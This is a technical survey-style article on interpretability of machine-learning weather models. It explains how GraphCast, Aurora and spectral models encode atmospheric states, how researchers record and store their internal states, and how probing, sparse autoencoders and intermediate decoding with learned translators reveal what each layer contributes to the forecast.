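# Probing and dictionary learning on the internal states of global machine-learning weather models

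## How a machine-learning weather model turns one atmospheric state into the next

A machine-learning weather model is a neural network that forecasts the global atmosphere from patterns it has learned in archives of past weather. The older method, numerical weather prediction, solves the equations of fluid motion on a supercomputer. Since 2023 several of these networks have matched or beaten the best numerical systems on standard scores while using a small fraction of the computing power.

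How these models arrive at a forecast is much less clear. Between input and output, they represent the weather as long lists of numbers with no physical labels, which researchers have begun to interpret. In probing, researchers train a small model to recover a known quantity, such as storm intensity, from the numbers. In dictionary learning, they split the numbers into many simpler components without deciding beforehand what the components should represent, then compare each one with the weather. In *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) suggest that a network might merely interpolate among situations in its training data, implicitly solve the known equations, or hold some new representation of the physics. Forecast scores alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, because a good score is compatible with all three.

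### ERA5, the six-hour step and the rollout

Most of the models learn from ERA5, a reanalysis by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The centre ran a fixed version of its physical forecasting model over past decades, repeatedly correcting the model's atmospheric state with observations. This produced a complete gridded estimate of the atmosphere, including places that had no instruments.

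Google DeepMind's *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) learned from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017. It represents one state of the weather on a grid of 721 × 1,440 = 1,038,240 points, spaced a quarter of a degree apart, or about 28 km at the equator. Each point has five surface variables (temperature, two wind components, sea-level pressure and precipitation) and six atmospheric variables at each of 37 pressure levels. That makes 5 + 6 × 37 = 227 numbers per point, and about 236 million for the whole state.

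GraphCast takes two such states, six hours apart, and predicts the state six hours after the later one:

X̂(t+1) = GraphCast(X(t), X(t−1))

The second input state shows how the weather has recently been changing. In early experiments, two input states worked better than one, and a third did not help enough to justify the extra memory. For longer forecasts, the model takes its own prediction as the next input, a procedure called a rollout. A ten-day forecast takes 40 passes, which a single processor chip completes in under a minute. The developers trained GraphCast first on single steps and then on rollouts of up to 12 steps. The longer training rollouts improved forecasts at long lead times but also made them blurrier, because a smooth field has a lower expected squared error when the outcome is uncertain.

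Only weather fields carry over from one step of the rollout to the next. The network discards its internal states after each step and computes new ones from the new input, so a ten-day forecast made in six-hour steps has 40 separate sets of internal states.

### One grid point through GraphCast

Hurricane Laura made landfall in Louisiana as a Category 4 storm at about 06:00 UTC on 27 August 2020. GraphCast would use the atmospheric states at 00:00 and 06:00 to predict the one at 12:00, including conditions at the grid point at 31.5° N, 93.0° W, inland in western Louisiana.

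The point enters the model as 474 numbers. Of these, 454 are the values of 227 weather variables at each of the two input times. Another 15 describe sunlight at the top of the atmosphere, the time of day and the time of year, for the two input times and the target time. The last five are constants: whether the point is land or sea, the height of the ground, and its position in latitude and longitude.

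The encoder turns weather fields into latent vectors, which are lists of numbers without a stated physical meaning. A small neural network first converts the 474 numbers at each grid point into 512. The model then passes this information to the nearest nodes of a coarser spherical mesh, where each node combines the information from about 40 surrounding grid points on average. The mesh has 40,962 nodes, roughly one for every 12,500 square kilometres, so a hurricane covers several. Each node now has a vector of 512 numbers that represents the column of air above it. Together, these vectors form the model's latent state, which contains about 21 million numbers, compared with 471 million weather values in the two inputs.

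The processor updates this latent state in 16 rounds, or layers. In each round, a small network computes a message for every mesh link from the vectors of the nodes at its two ends. Each node adds up the messages from the links that end at it, and a second small network computes an update from that sum and the node's current vector. Some links join neighbours and others span long distances, so conditions far away over the continent can affect the Louisiana nodes within a few rounds.

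The decoder turns latent vectors back into weather variables. The Louisiana grid point lies inside one triangle of the mesh, and the decoder computes the output for that point from the vectors at the triangle's three corners. The output is 227 numbers, the predicted changes between 06:00 and 12:00. Adding them to the 06:00 values gives the forecast.

The encoder and decoder do some of the forecasting themselves, without any exchange of information between mesh nodes. Beylich and colleagues skipped all 16 processor layers and sent the encoder's output, after a learned adjustment, straight to the decoder. For most variables, the resulting error was about 30 to 70 per cent of that of a forecast of no change. Two input times and a small neighbourhood give the model local gradients in time and space. Together with the position and the hour, these seem to be enough to predict how a large-scale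 wave will move or how the ground will warm in the morning.

### Three ways to move information around the globe

Nearly all current global models share this encoder, processor and decoder design. They differ in how the processor passes information between locations, which determines what form the internal states take.

GraphCast is an example of a model that uses message passing on a mesh. The mesh is set before training and fixes which locations exchange information directly, so training determines only what they exchange.

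Aurora, from Microsoft Research, uses windowed attention. *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2024) describes an encoder that converts inputs of varying resolution into a three-dimensional latent state, and a processor that is a Swin Transformer. The encoder cuts the map into small square patches, and each patch at each latent level becomes one vector. In an attention block, every vector receives a weighted mixture of the others, with weights that the network computes from the vectors themselves. Attention between all pairs of vectors on the globe would take too much computation, so the model restricts it to windows and shifts the window borders from one block to the next so that information can cross them. *Task-Adaptive Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Weather Foundation Models* (2025) lists the default settings as patches of 4 × 4 grid points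 and windows of 2 levels by 6 by 12 patches. On a quarter-degree grid, such a window spans 6° of latitude and 12° of longitude. Aurora's middle blocks work on coarser grids, where the same window covers more of the Earth. ArchesWeather is a much smaller model of the same general kind.

Beylich and colleagues compared these three models, in the versions below.

| | GraphCast | Aurora | ArchesWeather-M |
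|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 36.7 million | 1.3 billion | 89 million |
| Processor blocks | 16 | 48 | 32 |
| Vertical levels in the latent state | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Time step | 6 hours | 6 hours | 24 hours |
| Forecast grid | 0.25° | 0.25° | 1.5° |
| Direct output | change since last input | full new state | change since last input |
| Training cost | 896 TPU-days | 600 A100-days | 5 A100-days |

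Neural operators, the remaining family, mix information in spectral space. Any field on the globe can be written as a sum of waves, from planet-wide to very fine. A spectral block computes the strength of each wave, applies learned weights to those strengths and converts the result back into a map. Because each wave spans the whole globe, one block connects every place with every other. The original FourCastNet used ordinary Fourier waves, which suit a flat rectangle better than a sphere. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) uses spherical harmonics, the corresponding waves on a sphere. According to *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026), FourCastNet 3 has an encoder, eight neural operator blocks and a decoder, forecasts at 0.25° resolution in six-hour steps, and produces ensembles (sets of alternative forecasts).

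Some models of this kind are now in routine use. ECMWF made its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) operational in February 2025, alongside its physics-based model (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*). Research on internal states has mostly used other models, most often GraphCast, whose code and trained weights anyone can download.

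### The residual stream and the meaning of a direction

GraphCast's processor layers never replace the latent state outright. Each one adds something to it. If v(i) is the latent vector at some location after i blocks, and F(i) is the update that the next block computes from the latent state, then

v(i+1) = v(i) + F(i)

and the final vector is the encoder's output plus the sum of all the updates. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, a term from work on language models. Whatever an early block adds stays in the stream unless a later block cancels it, so a snapshot at layer 8 contains everything the model will pass on to layer 9. GraphCast complicates this a little by keeping a second running state on the mesh links. The decoder does not read that state, though, and MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, treat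 the node vectors as the closer counterpart of a language model's residual stream. In Aurora and ArchesWeather the stream runs unbroken only within a stage of constant resolution. Between stages, a learned linear map mixes the numbers.

Each of the 512 numbers at a node is a channel of the latent state, also known as a neuron, and there is no general reason why a single channel should measure anything in particular. Suppose a network has two channels and has to keep track of storm strength s and daytime heating d. It could store s in one channel and d in the other. It could just as well store s + d and s − d, because the next layer can recover s by adding the two channels and halving the result. In the second arrangement, each channel depends on both storm strength and daytime heating, so neither channel measures storm strength on its own.

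The choice of axes for the 512-channel latent space is largely arbitrary. A layer multiplies the latent vector v by a matrix W. Rotating all the latent vectors by a matrix R and replacing W with WR⁻¹ leaves the result unchanged, since WR⁻¹Rv = Wv. Training scores only the forecast, so it doesn't favour one set of axes over another. Researchers describe this by saying that the latent space has no privileged basis. In GraphCast the freedom to rotate is not quite complete, because the small networks end in a normalisation step that rescales each channel separately, so some channels could line up with something physical.

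Individual channels mostly don't seem to correspond to recognizable weather features, at least for storms. MacMillan and Ouellette trained a simple classifier on each channel at GraphCast's eighth layer to predict whether a tropical cyclone lay over the node. They scored the results with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 1 for a perfect match. The best channel reached 0.01, while a combination of channels found with a sparse autoencoder, a form of dictionary learning, reached 0.48. Cyclones occupy only about one node in 10,000, and for an event this rare, a channel with a very low F1 can still carry some real information, but the gap between the two scores is very wide.

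Behind the search for such combinations stands the linear representation hypothesis: the idea that a network represents a concept as a direction in its latent space, and the strength of the concept at a given place as the distance the latent vector extends along that direction. In symbols,

v ≈ b + α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + …

where b is a constant offset, each w is the direction for one concept, and each α is the strength of that concept here and now. Dictionary learning adds the assumption that only a few of the α differ from zero at any one place. If the hypothesis holds, a weighted sum of channels is enough to read a concept out of the model, and adding a multiple of w is enough to strengthen it.

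Nothing in the architecture guarantees that the model represents each feature as a single direction in its latent state. The seasons, for instance, are cyclical, and a single direction cannot represent a cycle. In *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?*, Kasteleyn and Lucic (2026) found a direction in Aurora's latent state that separates winter from summer but leaves spring and autumn overlapping. They suggest that the overlap may be due to the limits of a linear method.

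### Two questions about Hurricane Laura

One can ask of a forecast which of its inputs mattered. Input attribution is the name for methods that score how much each input variable or region influenced a prediction. The simplest, saliency, takes the gradient of one output with respect to every input. For a machine-learning model this is the same calculation as the adjoint sensitivity that meteorologists already use with physical models, as *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out. Other methods hide random parts of the input and measure how the output changes; Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues (2026), in *GeoXplain*, apply both kinds to Aurora. A third method, Integrated Gradients, compares the real input x with a baseline input x′ and adds up gradients along the straight path between them. The score of input i is

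(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the path

where f is the chosen output. The scores of all inputs sum to f(x) − f(x′), so they divide up the whole difference between the actual prediction and the baseline one.

In *GNN-VIEW*, Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) applied Integrated Gradients to a GraphCast-style model with a 1.5° grid, for Hurricane Laura and the Louisiana grid point followed above. The model accurately predicted the temperature at 925 hPa, a level near the ground. The same temperature field six hours earlier dominated the attribution for this prediction, with its influence concentrated around the grid point. The model predicted rainfall badly, and the ranking of inputs for rainfall was fairly flat. Geopotential (a measure of the height of pressure surfaces) and temperature at higher altitudes ranked highest, while moisture and wind contributed little or nothing.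 The team hypothesizes that at this coarse resolution the model relies instead on a correlation between rain and the large-scale circulation.

Attribution cannot confirm that, because it does not show what the network computed from those inputs. The same ranking could come from a network that identified a hurricane from the pressure field and then predicted the wrong rainfall for it, or from one that never identified the storm at all.

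Telling these cases apart requires examining what the model represents and uses internally. For Laura, this means checking whether the latent vectors at the nodes over Louisiana have a substantial component along a direction that also marks other tropical cyclones and little else. No input variable labels tropical cyclones, so the network would have had to compute such a signal from pressure, wind and the other inputs. The combination of channels that MacMillan and Ouellette found in GraphCast is a candidate because it is active at cyclones in all the major ocean basins from 2019 to 2021, which includes Laura's season. However, the rainfall example involves a different network, so this combination cannot explain that error.

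A direction in the latent state may track hurricanes accurately even if no later layer uses it. The only way to show whether the output depends on that direction is to change the latent state during a forecast.

The answers to the two questions can differ, even within one model. Kasteleyn and Lucic examined both in the small version of Aurora. In an attribution test on a severe European storm of 1987, the influential inputs lay along the storm's fronts. In the latent state, stormy days over the United States in 2005 did not form a group separate from calm ones. The second result is based on 17 stormy days and on averages over the whole country, which could easily have hidden the local effect of a single cyclone.

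## Recording the internal states of mesh, transformer and spectral models

A weather model discards its latent states as it runs, so researchers have to rerun it on past weather and save them. A probe or dictionary can recover only what the saved states contain, so the choice of states and weather limits every later result.

### Getting the states out of the software

Aurora and ArchesWeather run in PyTorch, a programming library that lets users attach a small function, called a hook, to any block of a network without changing the model's code. Each time the block runs, PyTorch passes its output to the hook, which can save it. GraphCast uses a different library, JAX, which normally compiles the whole forecast step into one program that returns only the forecast. Beylich and colleagues point out that users therefore have to modify GraphCast's processor code so that the program also returns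 the internal vectors. MacMillan and Ouellette write that they "installed hooks" in GraphCast, presumably meaning they made a similar edit.

Researchers usually copy a model's internal state at the end of a layer. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models*, Tempest, Beylich and Craig (2026) save GraphCast's vectors there, after the layer has normalised its update and added it to the running state.

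### The storage sum for GraphCast

One layer of GraphCast has 40,962 nodes with 512 channels each, or 20,972,544 numbers. At four bytes per number (32-bit form), a snapshot of one layer takes 84 MB. MacMillan and Ouellette recorded 40 years of weather at six-hour intervals:

40 × 365.25 × 4 ≈ 58,400 snapshots

58,400 × 40,962 ≈ 2.39 billion vectors

2.39 billion × 512 × 4 bytes ≈ 4.9 TB

That is for one layer. All 16 layers would take about 78 TB.

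GraphCast also keeps a vector of 512 numbers on each of its 327,660 mesh edges. The mesh has eight times as many edges as nodes, so saving one layer's edge states would add another 39 TB. MacMillan and Ouellette saved only the nodes, partly for this reason. Beylich and colleagues ignored the edges because their method sends a node state straight to the decoder, which does not use edge states. That reasoning doesn't apply to experiments that alter a node vector and let the remaining layers run, because those layers use the edge states.

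GraphCast runs 40 steps in under a minute, so 58,400 single steps take about a day. Each input atmospheric state has 236 million values, or 0.94 GB, and 40 years of them come to about 55 TB before compression, eleven times the size of the saved layer. Liu and colleagues took their inputs from WeatherBench 2, a public archive that already holds ERA5 at GraphCast's resolution and time step.

Beylich and colleagues at LMU Munich report about 17 TB of data. This covers the states of GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather for every six-hourly forecast of 2020, along with forecasts decoded at each depth for 48 start times. GraphCast's 17 states per forecast (the encoder's output and 16 layers) take up 2.1 TB in 32-bit form over 1,462 forecasts. Aurora probably accounts for most of the rest. It uses patches of 4 × 4 grid points and four vertical levels, so one full-resolution state has 259,200 vectors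 of 512 numbers, more than six times as many as a GraphCast layer. The group considered the data too large to publish. It released the trained translators, summary statistics and the states for one forecast, so anyone who wants the rest has to recompute it.

### Smaller recordings

Several groups have worked with much less data. Tempest and colleagues use the small version of GraphCast, which has a 1° grid and 10,242 nodes. All 16 layers of one forecast amount to 83,902,464 numbers, or 336 MB. Cheon (2026), in *Beyond Linear Superposition*, recorded one layer of SONNY, a 20.5-million-parameter transformer with a 1.5° grid. The recording covers 500 days with 7,200 patches each, which gives 3.6 million vectors of 384 numbers, or 5.5 GB. Training each dictionary took about four hours on a single graphics processor.

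Sampling is another way to save space. Hu, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry*, studied a version of Aurora that forecasts air pollution. Because neighbouring patches and successive times are very similar, they sampled patch vectors from different places, dates and lead times instead of keeping whole maps. This let them cover all 48 processor blocks. Training the 48 dictionaries took about 400 A100 GPU-hours.

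It isn't clear how much data a dictionary needs. MacMillan and Ouellette found that their dictionary's error levelled off only after at least 20 years of states. But they used each vector only once, so the improvement could have come from more varied weather, more training steps or both. They also note that a different learning rate might change the result. Cheon used a much smaller set and trained on it for 100 passes.

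Long records provide more examples of rare events. Tropical cyclones cover about one GraphCast node in 10,000, or about four nodes per snapshot. Forty years of snapshots would contain roughly 240,000 cyclone vectors. At the same rate, Cheon's 3.6 million vectors would contain about 360.

### Which layer, which years and which inputs

Most published results on GraphCast's features come from layer 8. MacMillan and Ouellette chose it as a middle layer, without a test showing that it was the best. Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, recorded the same layer because they reused the same dictionary. The choice matters because a map of layer 8 partly shows the forecast. Liu and colleagues recorded all 16 layers and found that the leading cyclone features of the early layers fit the storm's current position better, while those from layer 8 onward fit its position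 six hours later.

The choice of years matters because states from GraphCast's training period, 1979 to 2017, show how the network handles weather it has already fitted. Liu and colleagues trained their dictionaries on those years and checked the reconstructions on 2018 to 2021. Beylich and colleagues had only 2020, and split its GraphCast forecasts into 1,170 for training their translators and 292 for validation. Validating on part of the same year is a weaker test than validating on a separate year, because slow anomalies, such as an unusually warm ocean, can affect both parts.

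Researchers also have to decide whether each step starts from the model's own previous prediction (a free rollout) or from ERA5 (teacher forcing). Teacher forcing is simpler for a large archive because each step is independent and the states correspond to weather that actually occurred, so researchers can compare them directly with storm records.

Teacher forcing and a free rollout can produce quite different states. Gu and Last compared them for Hurricane Ida in 2021 by adding up the activation of the cyclone feature that MacMillan and Ouellette had found over the Gulf of Mexico and the Caribbean. After 48 hours the total was 213 under teacher forcing, 85 per cent more than in the free rollout. Some of that gap must come from the forecast, because GraphCast tends to predict too little strengthening in such storms. One storm is not enough to tell whether the model also represents equally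 strong storms differently in a rollout. Liu and colleagues, who used only single steps, leave open the possibility that it does.

In their steering experiments on GraphCast, MacMillan and Ouellette fitted their dictionary to states from single steps from ERA5, then used it to alter states in 40-step rollouts. This is a weakness because the inputs become smoother during a rollout and drift away from the training data. Hu and colleagues avoided this mismatch by including later rollout steps in their training sample.

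| Study | Model | Depth recorded | Weather | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacMillan and Ouellette | GraphCast, 0.25° | 16 layers, mainly layer 8 | 40 years from 1979 | ERA5, single steps |
| Liu and colleagues | GraphCast, 0.25° | 16 layers | 1979–2021 | ERA5, single steps |
| Gu and Last | GraphCast, 0.25° | layer 8 | 2007–2018 | ERA5 at every step |
| Beylich and colleagues | GraphCast, Aurora, ArchesWeather | every block | 2020 | single steps |
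| Cheon | SONNY, 1.5° | one layer | 500 days, 2016–2017 | ERA5 |
| Hu and colleagues | Aurora, air pollution | 48 blocks | June 2022–May 2023 | rollouts |

### What counts as a layer in Aurora

In GraphCast, layers 7 and 8 have the same nodes and the same number of channels. In Aurora, both the grid and the number of channels change between groups of blocks. The first six blocks work on the finest grid with 512 channels, the next ten on a coarser grid with 1,024, and the middle sixteen on the coarsest grid with 2,048. The next ten blocks return to the intermediate grid, and the last six to the finest. A vector from block 20 covers a larger area than one from block 5 and has four times as many numbers, so the same dictionary or probe can't be used for both. Comparing them requires translators that also map between resolutions.

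GraphCast has one vector for the whole column of air, but Aurora has four at each patch, one for the surface variables and three for the atmosphere above. Hu and colleagues treated each vector as a separate example, so their features can describe part of a column, but finding a vertically deep structure such as a cyclone may require combining all four vectors.

Aurora also has skip connections, which carry an early state past the middle of the network and feed it in again near the end. Beylich and colleagues traced them in version 1.8.0 of the code and found that they differ from the published diagram. The code adds the state after block 6 to the stream entering the last stage, then concatenates it with that stage's output. The decoder therefore receives 1,024 channels, of which 512 are a copy of the state after block 6. A probe that succeeds on the decoder's input could be reading information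 that bypassed 42 blocks.

Information missing from the middle blocks may still be present elsewhere in the model. This may be one reason stormy days were not distinct from other days in the latent states that Kasteleyn and Lucic examined. They used the small version of Aurora because their computing power was limited. They recorded its states only at the bottleneck, where resolution is coarsest, so details of individual storms could have bypassed that point through a skip connection.

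### Neural operators: places or waves

Neural operators do part of their work on waves that span the whole domain, so it is less obvious what to record. *Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators* (2026) gives the standard Fourier layer as

v(i+1)(x) = σ( W v(i)(x) + F⁻¹[ R F(v(i)) ](x) )

where v(x) is the latent vector at location x, F is the Fourier transform, F⁻¹ is its inverse, and R holds the learned weights on the wave strengths. The matrix W mixes the channels at each location separately. The function σ then bends each number nonlinearly. Only waves longer than a cutoff have weights in R, so finer detail can pass only through W.

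A spectral layer thus exchanges information between locations linearly, in spectral space, and applies its nonlinear step at each location in physical space. *Learning the solution operator of standing waves with a Fourier neural operator* (2026), a study of water waves, compares this to pseudo-spectral solvers, which also alternate between the two spaces. It cautions that the layers are not time steps, so a state from halfway through the network is not a forecast for half the interval.

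The original FourCastNet combines this idea with a transformer. It divides the map into patches, each with its own latent vector, and mixes the patches using a Fourier transform instead of the attention used in Aurora. Between blocks, its latent state is a grid of patch vectors.

For the spherical versions, *VistaCast* (2026) writes a field at colatitude θ (the angle from the North Pole) and longitude λ as

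f(θ, λ) = Σ f̂(ℓ, m) Y(ℓ, m)(θ, λ)

where each Y is one spherical harmonic and f̂ its strength. The degree ℓ sets the horizontal scale, and m counts the waves around a circle of latitude. *FourCastNet 3* keeps its latent state on a grid of 360 × 720 points throughout the processor. Some of its blocks switch to harmonics internally, while others use local filters on the sphere. The grid has 259,200 points, 6.3 times as many as GraphCast's mesh has nodes.

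In all these models, then, the state that passes from block to block is a set of maps. A researcher can convert it to waves, and the two forms hold the same information up to the finest scale the transform keeps. They suit different questions. A cyclone occupies a few grid points but contributes to a great many harmonics. If the same cyclone lies farther east by an angle λ₀, each coefficient changes to

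f̂(ℓ, m) e^(−imλ₀)

For weather events, recording internal states on the grid is better than recording their spectral coefficients. A dictionary trained on the coefficients would tend to need new features for the same storm at each longitude. The total power at each degree ℓ does not change when the storm moves in longitude, but it contains no information about position. It is a good measure of how strongly a block acts on planetary waves or on small eddies.

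Searches by model name turn up no published study that probes or decomposes the latent states of FourCastNet or its spherical successors. Nothing in the architecture prevents one. A dictionary that treats each location separately, as in GraphCast, could be trained on the grid vectors with a few changes:

- **Sampling by area.** GraphCast's nodes are spread almost evenly over the globe. On a regular latitude–longitude grid, half the points lie poleward of 45°, in only 29 per cent of the Earth's surface. Unless the sample corrects for this, the dictionary will favour polar weather. Aurora's patches have the same problem.
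- **Controlling the noise.** *FourCastNet 3* feeds random noise into every processor block to produce its ensembles, so the same weather can give different latent states. A recording should store the noise with the states, or average over many draws.
- **Checking the channels first.** In the standard Fourier layer, σ acts on each channel of the state separately, so rotating the channels would change the result. Single channels may therefore be more meaningful than in GraphCast. The argument is weaker for FourCastNet, whose blocks add their output to a running state.

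A more thorough change would give each feature a shape. Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators*, propose a dictionary in which every feature is a small spatial pattern with its own map of activations. The method selects the few features with the most energy over the whole domain, then keeps only the strongest locations in each map. It rebuilds the input by placing the patterns at those locations and adding them up, which it does in Fourier space. The dictionary also works at resolutions not used in training.

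Tolooshams and colleagues tested the method on images, where its features followed a handwritten digit as it moved, while an ordinary autoencoder kept switching to different features. This advantage would matter less for weather models, since the GraphCast dictionaries already apply the same features at every node and can follow a moving storm. The method could still help by representing a whole cyclone with one activation instead of separate activations at a cluster of nodes.

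Changing the transform would not be enough to adapt the method to the globe. In the simplest spherical convolution, the weights depend only on the degree ℓ, so every pattern is the same in all directions. Such patterns might be adequate for the core of a hurricane, but a front is long and narrow and would need a filter that can distinguish directions.

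## Decoding intermediate states with the model's own decoder

Every model of this kind has a decoder that turns latent vectors into weather maps in ordinary units. Normally the decoder receives only the state that leaves the last processor block. Intermediate decoding passes it an earlier state instead, so the maps show the forecast after, for example, eight blocks or none. The method needs no labelled storms and no prior decision about what to look for. Beylich and colleagues applied it to GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather in October 2026. LMU Munich's *Improved interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2025) had given a first example, for GraphCast alone, ten months earlier.

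### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The idea comes from language models. GPT-2 multiplies its last latent vector by a fixed matrix to get a score, or logit, for every word in its vocabulary. In 2020 a researcher writing as nostalgebraist multiplied vectors from the middle layers by the same matrix and found that they also gave sensible words. The post, *interpreting GPT*, named this method the logit lens. Given a text ending in "GPT-3, an aut", the lens showed "autoreceptor" at one layer and the correct word, "autoregressive", at a later one.

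The post also explains why the trick could have failed. The choice of axes is largely arbitrary, so a model could use different axes at every layer, and the output matrix would then turn the vectors from its middle layers into nonsense.

Some language models behave roughly like this. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens often returned the input word for more than half of the layers. They traced the failures to two properties of the residual stream. First, the updates from later blocks do not average to zero. The logit lens leaves them out by decoding v(i) directly, so the output matrix receives a vector that lacks a constant it was trained with. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, this skewed the predicted word frequencies by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the word frequencies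 predicted by the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differed by 0.0068 bits. Second, the channels vary together in different ways at different depths, which suggests that the model stores the same information along different directions in different layers.

Their remedy, the tuned lens, corrects both faults with one affine map per layer, that is, a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector:

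v(i) → A(i) v(i) + b(i)

Belrose and colleagues call this pair a translator. They trained each translator to make the decoded words match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. In *Jump to Conclusions*, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) independently proposed linear maps that estimate the final state from a middle state. The weather translators are closer to this second design because they also target the final latent state rather than the output.

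### Drift in the weather models

Beylich and colleagues found that decoding raw intermediate states without translators gave a higher loss than decoding with them, at every depth in all three weather models. Some variables took impossibly large values, particularly in the early layers, and the decoded maps showed traces of the mesh or the attention windows.

Maps of single channels suggest why the decoder misreads intermediate states. A channel that shows one spatial pattern early in the processor can show an unrelated one a few layers later, a change called representational drift. Suppose layer 4 stores storm strength in channel 10 and layer 16 stores it in channel 200. The decoder learned to read storm strength from channel 200, so it decodes layer 4 incorrectly even though the information is there. Of the channels the group inspected, some changed completely and others developed slowly.

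To measure the drift over all channels at once, the group computed a covariance matrix C(i) for each depth, which records how every pair of channels varied together over 2020 at a fixed location, averaged over the globe. The similarity of two depths is then

S(i, j) = ⟨C(i), C(j)⟩ / (‖C(i)‖ ‖C(j)‖)

where ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds them up, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of a matrix's product with itself. A value of 1 means that the channels vary together in the same proportions. In GraphCast the similarity falls steadily as the two layers move apart. In Aurora and ArchesWeather it falls gradually within a stage of constant resolution and drops to little or nothing between most stages.

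### Fitting the translators

For GraphCast the translated forecast is

X̂(i) = X(t) + decoder( W(i) v(i) + b(i) )

where X(t) is the latest input state and the decoder supplies the change. W(i) has 512 × 512 entries and b(i) has 512, which makes 262,656 numbers per layer. The same translator serves every mesh node, so it cannot learn anything particular to one place except through what the latent vector itself contains about position.

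Beylich and colleagues fitted W(i) and b(i) to minimise the mean squared difference between the translated vector and the final vector v(16), using the 2020 states described earlier. They started each matrix as the identity, which leaves a vector unchanged. In training, GraphCast's translators came within 1 per cent of convergence after 4 to 7 passes through the data, and half of Aurora's took at most two.

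Aurora and ArchesWeather need several translators in a row because the number of channels changes between stages. In Aurora, for example, one translator maps the intermediate-grid state after block 36 to the form it normally has at the end of that stage, after block 42. Aurora's own upsampling block then moves the result to the finest grid, where another translator maps it to the form expected after block 48. The skip connections feed in the state from block 6 as usual, and the decoder produces the weather. States from the coarsest grid pass through three translators and two upsampling blocks.

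The group also tried a single mapping straight to the final state, which is simpler but did worse because it ignored the high-resolution detail that the skip connections carry. The chained version makes the decoded maps harder to interpret, however, because good detail in a map decoded from Aurora's block 20 may have come from block 6.

After translation, the abrupt changes in the channel maps disappear. Each channel either resembles its final pattern from the start or begins as a weak version of that pattern and gains detail. The covariance matrices also become much more similar across depth, though less so in ArchesWeather. Beylich and colleagues conclude that most of the drift is a change of basis, with the same features stored along different directions.

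That conclusion is plausible, but the covariance test is weak support for it. The translators learned to reproduce the final state, so their output would resemble that state statistically wherever the fit succeeded at all. The group also warns that a few high-variance directions can dominate the measure. For example, if two independent channels have variances of 100 and 1 at one depth and 100 and 0 at another, the second channel has vanished, but S is still 0.99995. A direction that becomes active only at tropical cyclones would contribute very little variance, because so few nodes lie under one. It could appear, disappear or change its meaning between layers without any visible effect on S.

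### The error after each block

Beylich and colleagues decoded the intermediate state at every depth for 48 forecasts, starting at four times of day on the tenth of each month of 2020. They divided the mean squared error of each variable by that of persistence, a forecast that repeats the latest input. A value of 100 per cent means the decoded state is no more accurate than persistence.

The overall loss falls with every additional block in all three models, except at Aurora's sixth block, the last of its first stage, which raised the loss slightly in all 48 runs. The loss falls almost linearly in GraphCast and Aurora. In ArchesWeather, it falls most in the final four blocks, where the code joins the high- and low-resolution streams. Within each stage, the early blocks reduce the loss more than the later ones, and this pattern starts again when the resolution changes.

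The variables improve in a similar order in all three models. Sea-level pressure and z500 are accurate early and improve quickly. Specific humidity, which has much more fine structure, improves most near the end. This similarity is perhaps the most interesting part of the error curves, because a mesh network and two transformers could have differed.

The largest single reduction in error comes before any processor block has run. With the encoder and decoder alone, the squared error for most variables is 30 to 70 per cent of that of persistence in GraphCast, 50 to 85 per cent in Aurora and 60 to 80 per cent in ArchesWeather. Because these are squared errors, 30 per cent corresponds to a typical error a little over half that of persistence. The models cannot be ranked fairly by these percentages, because persistence is a much poorer forecast over ArchesWeather's 24-hour step than over the six-hour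 step of the other two.

The maps show recognisable weather patterns. For each model, the group correlated the change predicted by the encoder and decoder alone with the change predicted by the full model. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise and fall in the same places and in proportion. For z500, the correlations were 0.82 in GraphCast and 0.61 in both Aurora and ArchesWeather. Based on the squares of these values, a rescaled version of the early map accounts for about two-thirds of the variance in the full model's pattern in GraphCast and just over a third in the other two.

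These maps contain information beyond the latest trend, which is the difference between the two input states. In an example from 10 March 2020, the z500 change shows Rossby waves, the large meanders of the westerly winds, farther downstream than they appear in that difference. In GraphCast and Aurora, it also shows the twice-daily atmospheric tide.

For temperature at 2 m, the output of GraphCast's encoder and decoder has a correlation of 0.94 with the full forecast, compared with 0.45 for Aurora and 0.46 for ArchesWeather. Beylich and colleagues suggest that GraphCast benefits from having sunlight among its inputs.

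### How much of the skill comes from the translator

Beylich and colleagues write that the encoder's output "already constitutes a first prediction that can be extracted". They extract it using a map trained to predict the result of all 16 processor layers, so some of the prediction's skill may come from that map.

The algebra is short. Let U be the sum of all the processor's updates, so that v(16) = v(0) + U. The affine map of v(0) with the smallest squared error is

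W v(0) + b = v(0) + (best linear estimate of U from v(0))

If the processor's work is partly predictable from the vector it starts with, the translator does that part itself. Suppose GraphCast's encoder recorded only the hour and the sunlight at each node, and a processor layer turned morning sun into warming. From a year of examples, the translator would learn that morning sun goes with a warmer final state, and it would add the warming to the vector. The decoded map would then make it look as if the encoder had forecast the warming, when the translator had added it. A change of basis and a shortcut past the later layers both make W differ from the identity, and the training loss can't be used to tell them apart.

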